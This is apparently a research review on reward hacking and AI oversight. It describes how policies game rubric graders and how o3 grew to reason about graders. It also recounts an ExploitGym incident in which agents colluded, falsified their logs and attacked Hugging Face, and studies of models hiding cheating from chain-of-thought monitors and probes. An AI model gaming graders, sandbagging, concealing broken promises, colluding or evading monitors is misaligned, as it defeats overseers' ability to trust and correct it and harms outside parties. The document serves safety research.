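Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, provide evidence that doesn't depend on overall impressions. They took a language model's answers to questions from three medical benchmarks and had a second model, which didn't see the rubric, insert one error into each answer, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction. On all three benchmarks, the score most often stayed the same. Counting a tie as half a win, HealthBench's rubrics favoured the original answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

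Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of these errors, and in 80.3 per cent of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They strongly agreed about how serious wrong doses were, and these were among the errors the rubrics detected least well. Answer B in the headache example is therefore realistic.

Farrow and colleagues tried two ways to catch more of the errors. With a criterion added for each known type of error, the grader detected 90.6 per cent of fabricated evidence but also flagged real studies as fabricated, especially recent ones. Searching for evidence on each claim did well on a set of errors that the rubrics had missed, but it also flagged claims in 55.3 per cent of the original answers, some of which may have been genuine mistakes. If a training reward penalized true statements this often, a policy could exploit it in a new way, by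 making fewer claims.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly leaves out a fraction of the rubric's criteria for each question at each training step and computes the reward from the rest. It scores all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, because otherwise one answer could score higher than another only because its criteria were easier.

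Averaged over many steps, the method leaves the relative reward for each criterion unchanged, but it adds noise that most affects answers whose lead depends on a single criterion. For example, an answer about headaches that leads only because it ends with a stock sentence about urgent care loses its whole lead whenever that criterion is dropped, whereas an answer that is better on every criterion stays ahead. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this slows the learning of superficial tricks more than the learning of broad improvements, but they present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

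They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the models' answers to separate test questions. The table shows the scores Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Dropout | Best score in training | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
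| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On the science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. By the end, every science answer from the model without dropout reached the length limit, and its late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. In medicine, dropout rates from 20 to 50 per cent did at least as well as no dropout, but a rate of 60 per cent did slightly worse, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little.

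The table also suggests a simpler remedy, which is to stop training early. In both subjects, the best score without dropout was higher than the later average with it, so a developer who knew when to stop would gain more this way. The self-internalization gap might help developers choose that point. Dropout seems most useful to those who have to train for a long time or can't tell when the decline begins.

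Many rubrics contain near-duplicates, which weaken the method. If two criteria both reward clear organisation and each has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised the stronger judge's scores further in both subjects and for every size of model. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad lowered scores instead. In medicine, the late average fell to 27.0, perhaps because the weighting put more pressure on the criteria that the policy was learning to game.

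### Attacking the rubric before training

Dropout can't help with Answer B's overdose, because none of the headache criteria mentions the dose. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RubricArmor, that tries to find such omissions before training begins. The system starts with a rubric written by a language model and alternates between attacking and repairing it. In the attack, a model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. The verifier confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the defect is real and important.

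The repair step revises the rubric to catch the defect. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now scores lower and a reviewer approves the new criteria. In one example, an answer correctly named Paris as the capital of France but put it in Asia, and the original rubric checked only the name. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three consecutive rounds without a change.

A repair to the headache rubric might add a criterion with a weight of −5 for recommending more than 1,000 milligrams at once. Answer B would then score 12/17, or 0.71, and Answer A would score 15/17, or 0.88.

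Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics identified the better answer 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.0 per cent for the best existing method and 70.1 per cent for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy fell to 71.7 per cent when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out bad answers, and to 72.8 per cent when it wrote answers that satisfied the rubric without looking for defects. The finished rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

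Yang, Zhang and colleagues also trained three small models with these rubrics, and RubricArmor came first on 13 of 15 measures. On one model, an older method won slightly more comparisons, but RubricArmor led after adjustment for length. This suggests that its rubrics reward padding less, which the researchers call indirect evidence of less reward hacking. They didn't report whether the training score and a stronger judge's score diverged, which would be more direct evidence.

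A written rubric is risky because anyone can look for answers that satisfy its criteria for the wrong reasons. RubricArmor lets the rubric's owner look for these answers first and repair the rubric. But its attacker gets at most seven rounds per question, while a policy in training produces a great many answers. Both the attack and the repair also rely on a language model to detect bad answers, so an answer that recommends an overdose of paracetamol will survive every round if that model lacks the correct maximum dose.

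### Finding out when hacking began

If prevention fails, a developer can still look for signs of hacking in the training records. The experiments with planted quirks can test this approach, because the researchers know which quirk the policy learned and roughly when. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that reads the questions, answers, scores and rubrics from a training run, and gave it no information about the quirk. The agent compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, and narrows down when the change began.

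The agent reported hacking in all six runs where it occurred. Its timing estimates were off by a total of 120 steps, including 82 in the run with the format quirk, where the change was gradual. General-purpose coding agents also detected all six cases but estimated the timing less accurately. Two simpler monitors, which looked at each step separately, missed three of the six runs. A single answer that ends with a blessing may just look polite, and the pattern is visible only when blessings become common over hundreds of steps.

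Since all six runs contained hacking, this test can't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted quirk, whereas an ordinary verifier has many weaknesses that a policy could exploit at once. The agent doesn't fix anything, so a developer who gets a warning still has to work out which criterion or verifier behavior to change.

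## Models that act on what they believe the grader rewards

Premise 4, that the reader gains from the score and not from the target property, clearly holds for a borrower who only wants the money. Language models are a harder case, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely whether or not the model knows that a grader exists. A model that has learned to end medical answers with a blessing, as in the experiments with planted quirks, may keep doing so whatever anyone tells it about the grader. An explanation is only useful to a model that has learned the more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing it.

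### Metagaming, reward-seeking and reward hacking

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario of its task. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move within it. For example, a model is metagaming if a user asks it to fix a bug without mentioning tests and it reasons that hidden tests will probably run on its answer. It is still metagaming if there are no hidden tests, or if it can't tell whether it is in training, in an evaluation or working for a real user.

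Reward-seeking means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader could be a reward model in training, a scoring program in an evaluation, or a monitor that watches the model in use. Reward hacking means gaming the reward or the score.

The three often occur together, but none implies another. The table shows three ways to handle a coding task, based partly on examples from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026).

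| What the model does | Metagaming | Reward-seeking | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks difficult tests as "skip" out of habit, without considering who checks the work | No | No | Yes |
| Wonders whether a monitor is watching, then ignores the question and does what the user asked | Yes | No | No |
| Reads in the task that a program will mark the code for correctness, and writes correct code to get the marks | No | Yes | No |

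The model in the last row does what the developers want for as long as the grader rewards what they intend. During that time it behaves like a model that cares about the developers' intentions, so you can't tell from good scores which kind of model it is. The two behave differently only when the grader makes mistakes, changes or is removed.

### How reasoning about graders grew in o3

OpenAI's o3 writes out its reasoning before it answers. One stage of its training used reinforcement learning purely to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. OpenAI tested copies of the model saved at different points in this stage, known as checkpoints, on difficult engineering tasks and alignment evaluations. An alignment evaluation puts a model in an invented situation that gives it some reason to lie, cheat or hide something, and tests whether it does. A second model checked o3's reasoning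 for metagaming.

During this stage, the share of alignment evaluations in which the model remarked that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, even though the training contained no alignment tasks. It never made this remark about the engineering tasks, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In Log Falsification, an evaluation where the model has to decide whether to falsify records that break a limit, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. The model also got little better at telling evaluations from real use when researchers asked it directly, so it had probably become more inclined to think about oversight rather than better at detecting it.

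The increase depended on the consequences of the model's score. In an evaluation called Sandbagging, the model reads that a quiz score above some threshold will stop its developers from deploying it, which gives it a reason to do badly on purpose. Over training, the model reasoned much more about being evaluated. This reasoning did not increase in a second version, where a score below the threshold would stop deployment.

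Safety training had very different effects on different evaluations. The table shows the share of attempts with metagaming at the end of the capabilities stage and in the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

| Evaluation | Before safety training | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task: will the model claim to have finished it? | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |
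| Sandbagging | 23.5% | 54.5% |

In Log Falsification, the rate of bad behaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent, and metagaming fell too. The model may have learned to be honest for the right reasons, or it may have learned to think about graders without writing it down. OpenAI was still looking for a way to tell which. In Sandbagging, the rate of bad behaviour rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

Metagaming seems to be rare outside evaluations. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding tool, and in about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns in a sample from ChatGPT. These figures only include cases that an automatic search had flagged, so they could be too low. They also come from more recent traffic and don't measure how often o3 did this. Still, they are far lower than the rates in the evaluations, most of which included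 some kind of reviewer, test or penalty.

### A game without a rulebook

Critics of the study have attacked its definition of metagaming. Players of a tabletop game agree on what is outside the game because they have read the rules. A language model has only the text it is given, and must infer what the author had in mind. Someone who sets a coding exercise may want the model to consider how somebody will mark it, as a sensible student would, while someone else may find the same reasoning suspicious. The model can't distinguish these cases without reasoning about the author, who is also outside the exercise.

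At least one of OpenAI's examples is open to this criticism. The model had to say whether a passage was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior", and it speculated at length about where the question came from. The question is so unclear that a person might well have done the same.

Defenders of the study accept that the concept is loose, but point to cases that are easier to judge. In the impossible coding task, for example, the model considered whether hidden tests would catch its method of getting around the requirements. OpenAI also never presented metagaming as harmful in itself, and found no sign that the model had taken on the villainous persona seen in some other training experiments.

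The criticism is a good reason to distrust any single figure for how much a model metagames, since a judge with a vague definition could easily count too many cases or too few. It is less of a problem for the trend, because the judge used the same definition at every checkpoint, and vagueness alone wouldn't make the count rise.

A more serious weakness is that the reasoning may have little to do with the action. In one evaluation, the model fills in a private survey about its attitude to power and then has to give a copy of its answers to a safety board. Over the capabilities stage, it reasoned increasingly about oversight and reward but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. Actions can also be aimed at a grader without such reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that on evaluations designed to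 reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of attempts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

To find out whether a belief about the grader affects behaviour, an experimenter has to change the belief and see what happens.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Marks and colleagues tested an early version of this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model on documents describing supposed biases of reward models, and it then exploited biases it had never been trained to exploit. The documents worked like a published rule, because the model could act on them in cases where it had never been rewarded for doing so. But Marks and colleagues set out to build a model that exploited its reward model, so their result doesn't show whether ordinary training produces one.

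Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed a test for models that nobody has built to seek reward. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a loop or with a one-line form called a comprehension, and both work. The researchers had a language model write thousands of memos, articles and transcripts set in a world where OpenAI's grader gives higher marks for comprehensions, while OpenAI's leadership prefers loops. They trained one copy of the model being tested on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same programming tasks.

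Let R(G_f, D_¬f) be the rate at which the first copy uses feature f (comprehensions), which it believes the grader G prefers and the developer D doesn't. The second copy believes the reverse, and its rate is R(G_¬f, D_f). The grader gap is

R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f).

A model that always followed the grader would use comprehensions every time in the first copy and never in the second, for a gap of 100 percentage points. A model that always followed its developers would have a gap of −100. If a model ignored both, or tended to use comprehensions regardless, both copies would use them equally often and the gap would be zero.

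Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be much easier, and this sometimes works. In one test, the user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even ones. A late o3 checkpoint answered 4. But the claims in these prompts are false and often silly, such as a decree from OpenAI's leadership about loops, so a capable model may not believe them. The model may also recognise the test and do what it thinks the tester wants. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, and another took the stated preference for a trap, so both would have looked like models that don't seek reward.

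Documents avoid some of this because the model learns the claim in training, as it learns other facts, instead of reading it in the task as a suspicious statement. The documents must not describe how AI models respond to the grader, because a copy could then simply imitate those models.

The opposing preference is meant to rule out an innocent explanation. A model that learns only that the grader likes comprehensions may use more of them because it infers that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem, which they call belief transfer, in their first experiments. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law that required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law and switched to comprehensions. When the documents explicitly describe the other party as wanting the opposite,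 the model can't please both. Both copies also read about both styles, so exposure to comprehensions alone should affect each copy about equally.

For most comparisons, the researchers measured the gap in log-odds, where a rate p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)). A feature that already appears 95 per cent of the time can rise by only five percentage points, however strongly the model favours the grader. Log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, so small changes there still count.

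### Breaking a promise to a supervisor

Because the choice of coding style harms nobody, Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and leaders who insist on honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then couldn't finish its coding task without that tool.

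| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in o3's capabilities training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. It also grew in Log Falsification, where it was small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

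In one attempt, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then noted that the grader runs tests and that the tests would fail. It made the promise, broke it and didn't tell the user.

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it read any documents as it did when it believed in a ruthless grader, so that belief had little effect on it. The other belief did change its behaviour, making it keep its promise more often than the early checkpoint did. A model that seeks reward is easier to steer in either direction. If it believes that the grader rewards honesty, it will be honest, and it will look like a success to whoever tests it.

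This could be a problem for safety training as well as for testing. When a model behaves badly in some situation, developers usually train it on more situations of that kind. Højmark and colleagues worry that a reward-seeking model would only learn what graders reward in those situations, and would still act on what it believes graders reward. It would then score as well as an honest model, so further training would have nothing to correct. They offer this as a hypothesis, and their experiments don't test it.

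### Where the gap grew and where it didn't

The coding-style experiments set four parties against each other in pairs: the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law. With three choices of style, this required 36 trained copies of each of the four checkpoints. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the gap between the grader and each other party grew in the grader's favour from the early to the late checkpoints. Gaps between the other parties, such as users and leadership, changed little.

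The increase varied by task. It was clear on short Python problems and on the task with the promise. On coding exercises in a realistic working environment, and on coding tasks combined with a moral dilemma, the gap grew against some rivals but was uncertain or slightly negative against others. The model may seek reward less in these settings, or it may not have recalled the documents there. Højmark and colleagues found that models could often repeat what they had learned when asked directly, but failed to recall it during a more complicated task. So a small gap in a realistic setting isn't good evidence that the model ignores what the grader rewards.

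A later checkpoint might also be better at learning from documents in general. The flat gaps between users and leadership don't rule this out, because a model that favored neither would have a gap of zero however well it remembered their wishes. The researchers checked this explanation separately, along with longer reasoning and several others, and concluded that none accounts for the increase.

All of this evidence comes from one training run and checkpoints with no safety training. It doesn't measure the o3 that people used.

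### Testing the test

To check that the grader gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues applied the method to models whose aims they already knew. They trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party each time. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points against users.

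On the other three kinds of task, the method failed to identify the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader. The researchers blame this version's training. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and this version had learned its role least well of the three. That explanation is plausible, and the version did favour users more than the original had. But the researchers offered the explanation after seeing the result, and they had also revised their training recipe many times before it worked reliably.

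A better test used two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research had trained on coding problems they could solve by changing the tests. Both learned to do so. After this training, the average gap in the grader's favour on short Python problems, for the choice between comprehensions and loops, rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Learning only to change the tests should not have widened the gap, because the documents about loops and quotation marks didn't mention that trick. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had the stronger tendency to reward hack.

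The increase appeared on most of the other tasks too. The main exception was Kimi on the task with the promise, where the results were too noisy to interpret. Training a model to hack one kind of test therefore seems to make it more responsive to graders in general, at least when it gives up nothing to please them. Choosing single quotes over double ones satisfies premise 3 with about as little sacrifice as possible, and these experiments don't measure how much the models would give up, or how much harm they would do, for a better score.

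### A scorer that wasn't there

In these experiments, the researchers chose what the model would believe. In other settings, a model has to form its own beliefs about how someone will score its work, and those beliefs may be wrong. This happened on a large scale in July 2026.

OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer security tasks. Each agent had to use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of text, called a flag, as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible, because the flaw doesn't give an attacker enough access. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them, meant to work in isolation, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI invited outside investigators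 to study the agents' behaviour. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. They didn't simply submit it, because they believed that the scorer would read the full record of their work and fail anyone who hadn't used the intended flaw. They believed this because they had read in their instructions that other methods would fail, and had concluded from the research paper about ExploitGym that a model would check the record.

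According to METR, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and an agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag it already had.

The agents instead spent days trying to get past the imaginary check. At least 20 per cent of the agents whose records METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. About 7 per cent falsified a small part of it, as far as METR could tell, only as an experiment. They made no attempt to disguise their written reasoning, even though anyone with the full record could have read that too.

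The attack on Hugging Face came from the same effort. METR had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and an agent could have several. The system labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for around 60 of them.

The pupils in section 1 who think that semicolons earn marks drop the belief once they see that semicolons don't help. The agents couldn't learn this way, because each one had stopped running by the time it got its verdict. Some tried to solve this by arranging for information about the scoring to reach other agents after they had stopped. One of these attempts revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer, but nothing that corrected the mistaken belief.

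Letting models believe in a strict scorer may not be a safe way to prevent cheating. The false belief did prevent the easiest form of cheating, but the agents looked for a way round the imaginary check and attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test. They knew that the attack was outside their task. Some had ethical doubts about it, but these very rarely stopped them.

### What the agents were after

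The incident looks like large-scale reward-seeking, but some of the behaviour doesn't fit that explanation. Agents regularly shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances so that others could learn how the scorer worked. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run early for this purpose after other agents urged it to.

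A model that cared only about its own score wouldn't do this unless it thought the score was already lost. Several of the volunteers did think so, because they had seen a flag obtained by the forbidden method and expected the scorer to find it in their records. Others wrote about fairness or helping their peers, and METR included this motive in its labels for 21 of the 100 agents. One OpenAI researcher noted that some of the agents' training had rewarded cooperation with other agents. The investigation did not cover whether that explains the behaviour.

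METR acknowledges that its three investigators had only six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word-pieces long. They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind about 5 per cent of the agents. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators didn't have time to check carefully how it had labelled the agents' motives. They also couldn't question the unreleased model behind the other 95 per cent. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR states that the report notes any omission important to its conclusions.

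The figures for motives also have the same weakness as the metagaming study, because they come from what the agents wrote. Nobody reran the test with agents that knew their methods wouldn't be checked. But the evidence for what the original agents believed is strong. They had a flag that would have earned full marks and didn't use it, which is hard to explain unless they expected the scorer to reject it.

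### Cheating in tests and in everyday use

Agents from the GPT-5.6 family had shown this tendency before. Højmark and colleagues note that when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

People who use such models every day disagree about how often the models cheat. Some programmers see it regularly, especially when an agent works alone for hours on a hard problem. Others say that the same models almost never cheat when discussing a design or making a small change. Both groups could be right. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as specific to certain kinds of task, and expect it to be strongest on tasks like those the model was trained on, such as writing code that has to pass tests. A conversation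 about software design has no hidden tests. The rate of cheating on a security benchmark is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in everyday office work, and vice versa.

Some bad habits also have nothing to do with beliefs about a grader. A model may keep using a stock phrase after the user complains about it, even though it can explain why the phrase is annoying. If the model were trying to please somebody, the complaint should have changed its behaviour. The agents in the Hugging Face incident changed their plans whenever they learned something new about the scorer. Correcting a false belief about the grader might have helped with those agents, but it wouldn't stop a model from using a stock phrase.

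## Training against a model's reasoning or its internal signals

METR could work out what the Hugging Face agents believed about their scorer because the agents had written it down. A developer who found such plans during training might want to penalise them. Many researchers advise against this, and their argument has four steps:

1. A model's written reasoning is informative because nothing rewards the model for making it look better.
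2. A penalty on bad-looking reasoning supplies such a reward.
3. Changing the reasoning can be easier than changing the behaviour.
4. The model therefore changes the reasoning, and developers learn less from it.

The same argument applies to activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

Step 3 depends on how much the model gains by misbehaving and how well it can hide the misbehaviour. Suppose a model solves coding tasks honestly 30 per cent of the time but can pass the tests 90 per cent of the time by cheating. A pass earns 1 point, and a monitor takes off 1 point whenever it detects cheating. The monitor always detects cheating that the model writes about, but detects it only 10 per cent of the time otherwise. On average, open cheating earns −0.1 points, honest work earns 0.3 and silent cheating earns 0.8.

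Let s be the success rate of silent cheating, h the success rate of honest work and q the chance that the monitor detects silent cheating. Honest work pays better than silent cheating only if the penalty λ satisfies

λ > (s − h) / q.

In the example, the penalty would have to exceed 6 points. If the monitor caught half of all silent cheating, 1.2 points would be enough. If it caught none, or flagged honest work as often as silent cheating, no penalty would help. But silent cheating may fail more often, because a model that can't write out its plan may not be able to carry it out. If s falls below h, the developer only has to deter open cheating.

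### Penalties on written reasoning

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested the argument in March 2025. They had found that a reasoning model's intentions often appear explicitly in its reasoning, including the intention to cheat on a coding task, so a second model could catch cheating by reading that reasoning. When they added the monitor's judgment to the training reward, the model learned to hide its intention and still cheated at a significant rate.

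Google later ran a similar experiment by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's safety work on Gemini 4 Argon, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) gives the details. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

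The fall of 61 per cent overstates the concealment. If the number of hacks rose by 26 per cent, in line with the signs in the solutions, there were 126 at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. Hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to 46, but openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. The model must have used fewer telltale words per hack, or stopped using them when it wasn't hacking. Someone reading the reasoning at the end of the run could still have found most of the hacks.

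In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably made the model stop mentioning hacking. It is less clear whether the penalty also affected the amount of hacking, since hacking can increase during training anyway. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### Accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

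Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. It disclosed in its 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had let reward code read the model's reasoning in about 8 per cent of training episodes. These episodes involved office work, graphical interfaces and some science and engineering tasks. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

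*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that this was at least the second such accident. An earlier one affected less than 0.01 per cent of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood thinks Anthropic could probably have caught the larger error by inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code. Because that error affected 8 per cent of episodes, the chance of missing it would have been 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of finding the smaller error. A more sensitive test is to change only the reasoning and check whether the reward changes.

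OpenAI found that some of its graders had also read the reasoning, in 1.5 per cent of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company concluded that this had probably done little harm. Access to the reasoning made no measurable difference to the graders' scores, and a general measure of how easily a monitor can read the model stayed fairly constant.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees but describes how both measurements could miss serious damage. Suppose the model mentions wanting power in 0.1 per cent of the exposed attempts, and the grader penalises it only for this. The grader would then penalise 1.5 attempts in every 100,000, too few to show up in either measurement. But the training may have involved around ten trillion tokens, by the reviewer's rough guess, so the penalised attempts could amount to about 150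 million tokens. That might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning its goal.

The reviewer puts the chance that something like this happened at about 3 per cent. OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning. Nearly all of them had more affected samples than any of the released models. Various properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, changed little. But the experiments didn't cover rare statements about bad intentions, which a model might learn to drop much sooner.

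### Rewards on answers alone

The first step assumes that training puts no pressure on reasoning that graders can't read. The 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that training can still influence this reasoning indirectly.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) shows that penalising bad content in a model's final answers can make its reasoning harder to monitor, even when the monitor used in training never sees that reasoning. The paper identifies two causes. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may carry the habit over into its reasoning, since the same network writes both. Second, reinforcement learning makes everything in a well-rewarded attempt more likely, including the reasoning, so if innocent-looking reasoning tends to precede innocent-looking answers, training will reinforce it.

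Each cause suggests a remedy. A developer can use separate models for the reasoning and the answer, or let the penalty on the answer affect only the answer's words. Drori and colleagues report that their remedies gave better combinations of readable reasoning and task performance than ordinary training did.

Redwood Research suspects that this kind of spillover explains more than the accidents do. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put noticeably less of their thinking into their reasoning text than OpenAI's do. He suspects the main cause is a weak distinction between reasoning and answers in Anthropic's models, which sometimes do their thinking in the answer. Nobody has published an experiment that separates the effects of spillover and the accidents in these models.

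New models can also learn habits from older ones. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts that earlier models had written. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, and the first in the chain had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Mythos could therefore have learned to do the same even if no grader had ever read its reasoning.

Reasoning can become harder to read even when nothing is penalised. OpenAI found that o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" during its capabilities training to refer to whoever might be checking its work. The researchers had to read many transcripts to notice this, and a monitor searching for "grader" or "reward" would have missed it.

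Developers may also be able to train in the opposite direction. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) sets out a training objective that rewards a model for writing reasoning that a monitor can use. A model could presumably game this objective too, by writing reasoning that scores well with the monitor used in training, so developers would need to check the result with a different monitor.

### Thoughts that a model has to write down

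Even if a model learns to leave things out of its written reasoning, it may not be able to leave out everything. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its thinking. But it does claim that in Mythos Preview, a long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, so the model can't have reasoned in a very sophisticated way about a topic the text doesn't mention.

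When Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model solved them just as well. This is evidence that the model was not hiding a code in its choice of words, since the paraphrase should have destroyed the code and lowered the score. Another test, SHADE-Arena, measures whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8 per cent of the time, up from roughly zero for earlier models.

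Redwood Research thinks training against reasoning mostly suppresses thoughts the model didn't need to write down. If that is right, step 4 is too sweeping. A developer who penalised reasoning could still see a complicated plan to break into another company's computers. But "this is probably a test" is a short thought, and a model can act on it without writing it down.

### Reading what the model doesn't write

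Activations may reveal such thoughts. The simplest tool for reading them is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on examples with known answers. A probe for false statements might calculate

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b)),

where a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned from the examples, and p is the estimated probability that the statement is false. Researchers also look for features, patterns of activation that correspond to a concept such as "this is a test", and describe them in words.

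Some newer tools translate activations directly into text. To build one, Anthropic's researchers train two copies of a model together. One copy describes a set of activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is accurate. This encourages informative descriptions, but it doesn't directly reward true or readable ones.

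Anthropic used interpretability tools on Mythos Preview during behavioural tests. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, the model suspected it was being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts without writing this down. Anthropic's system card, the document it published about the model's abilities and risks, also describes training transcripts in which the model was aware of graders but didn't mention them. The model sometimes writes such thoughts down. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from the card in which it accessed the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

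An estimate like the 29 per cent is hard to verify because there is no written statement to compare it with. While its models still write many of these thoughts down, OpenAI is using the written ones to test new detection methods. A method that detects written thoughts may still miss others that the model represents differently.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey announces that Anthropic's interpretability team is shifting from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving practical, and that the company runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

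### When a penalty from a probe produces honesty

A developer with a working probe for deception might want to use it in training. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) studies what happens in a coding environment where models naturally learn to cheat by hardcoding the expected test results. In this setting, a penalty from a deception probe can lead to three outcomes:

- **Honesty.** The model stops cheating.
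- **An obfuscated policy.** The model still cheats but writes text that doesn't set off the probe, typically by including a justification for the cheating.
- **Obfuscated activations.** The model writes deceptive text, but its activations have changed so that the probe no longer recognises the deception.

You might expect the penalty to cause the third outcome, since it depends on the activations. But the usual training method works differently. For each attempt, it adjusts the model in proportion to

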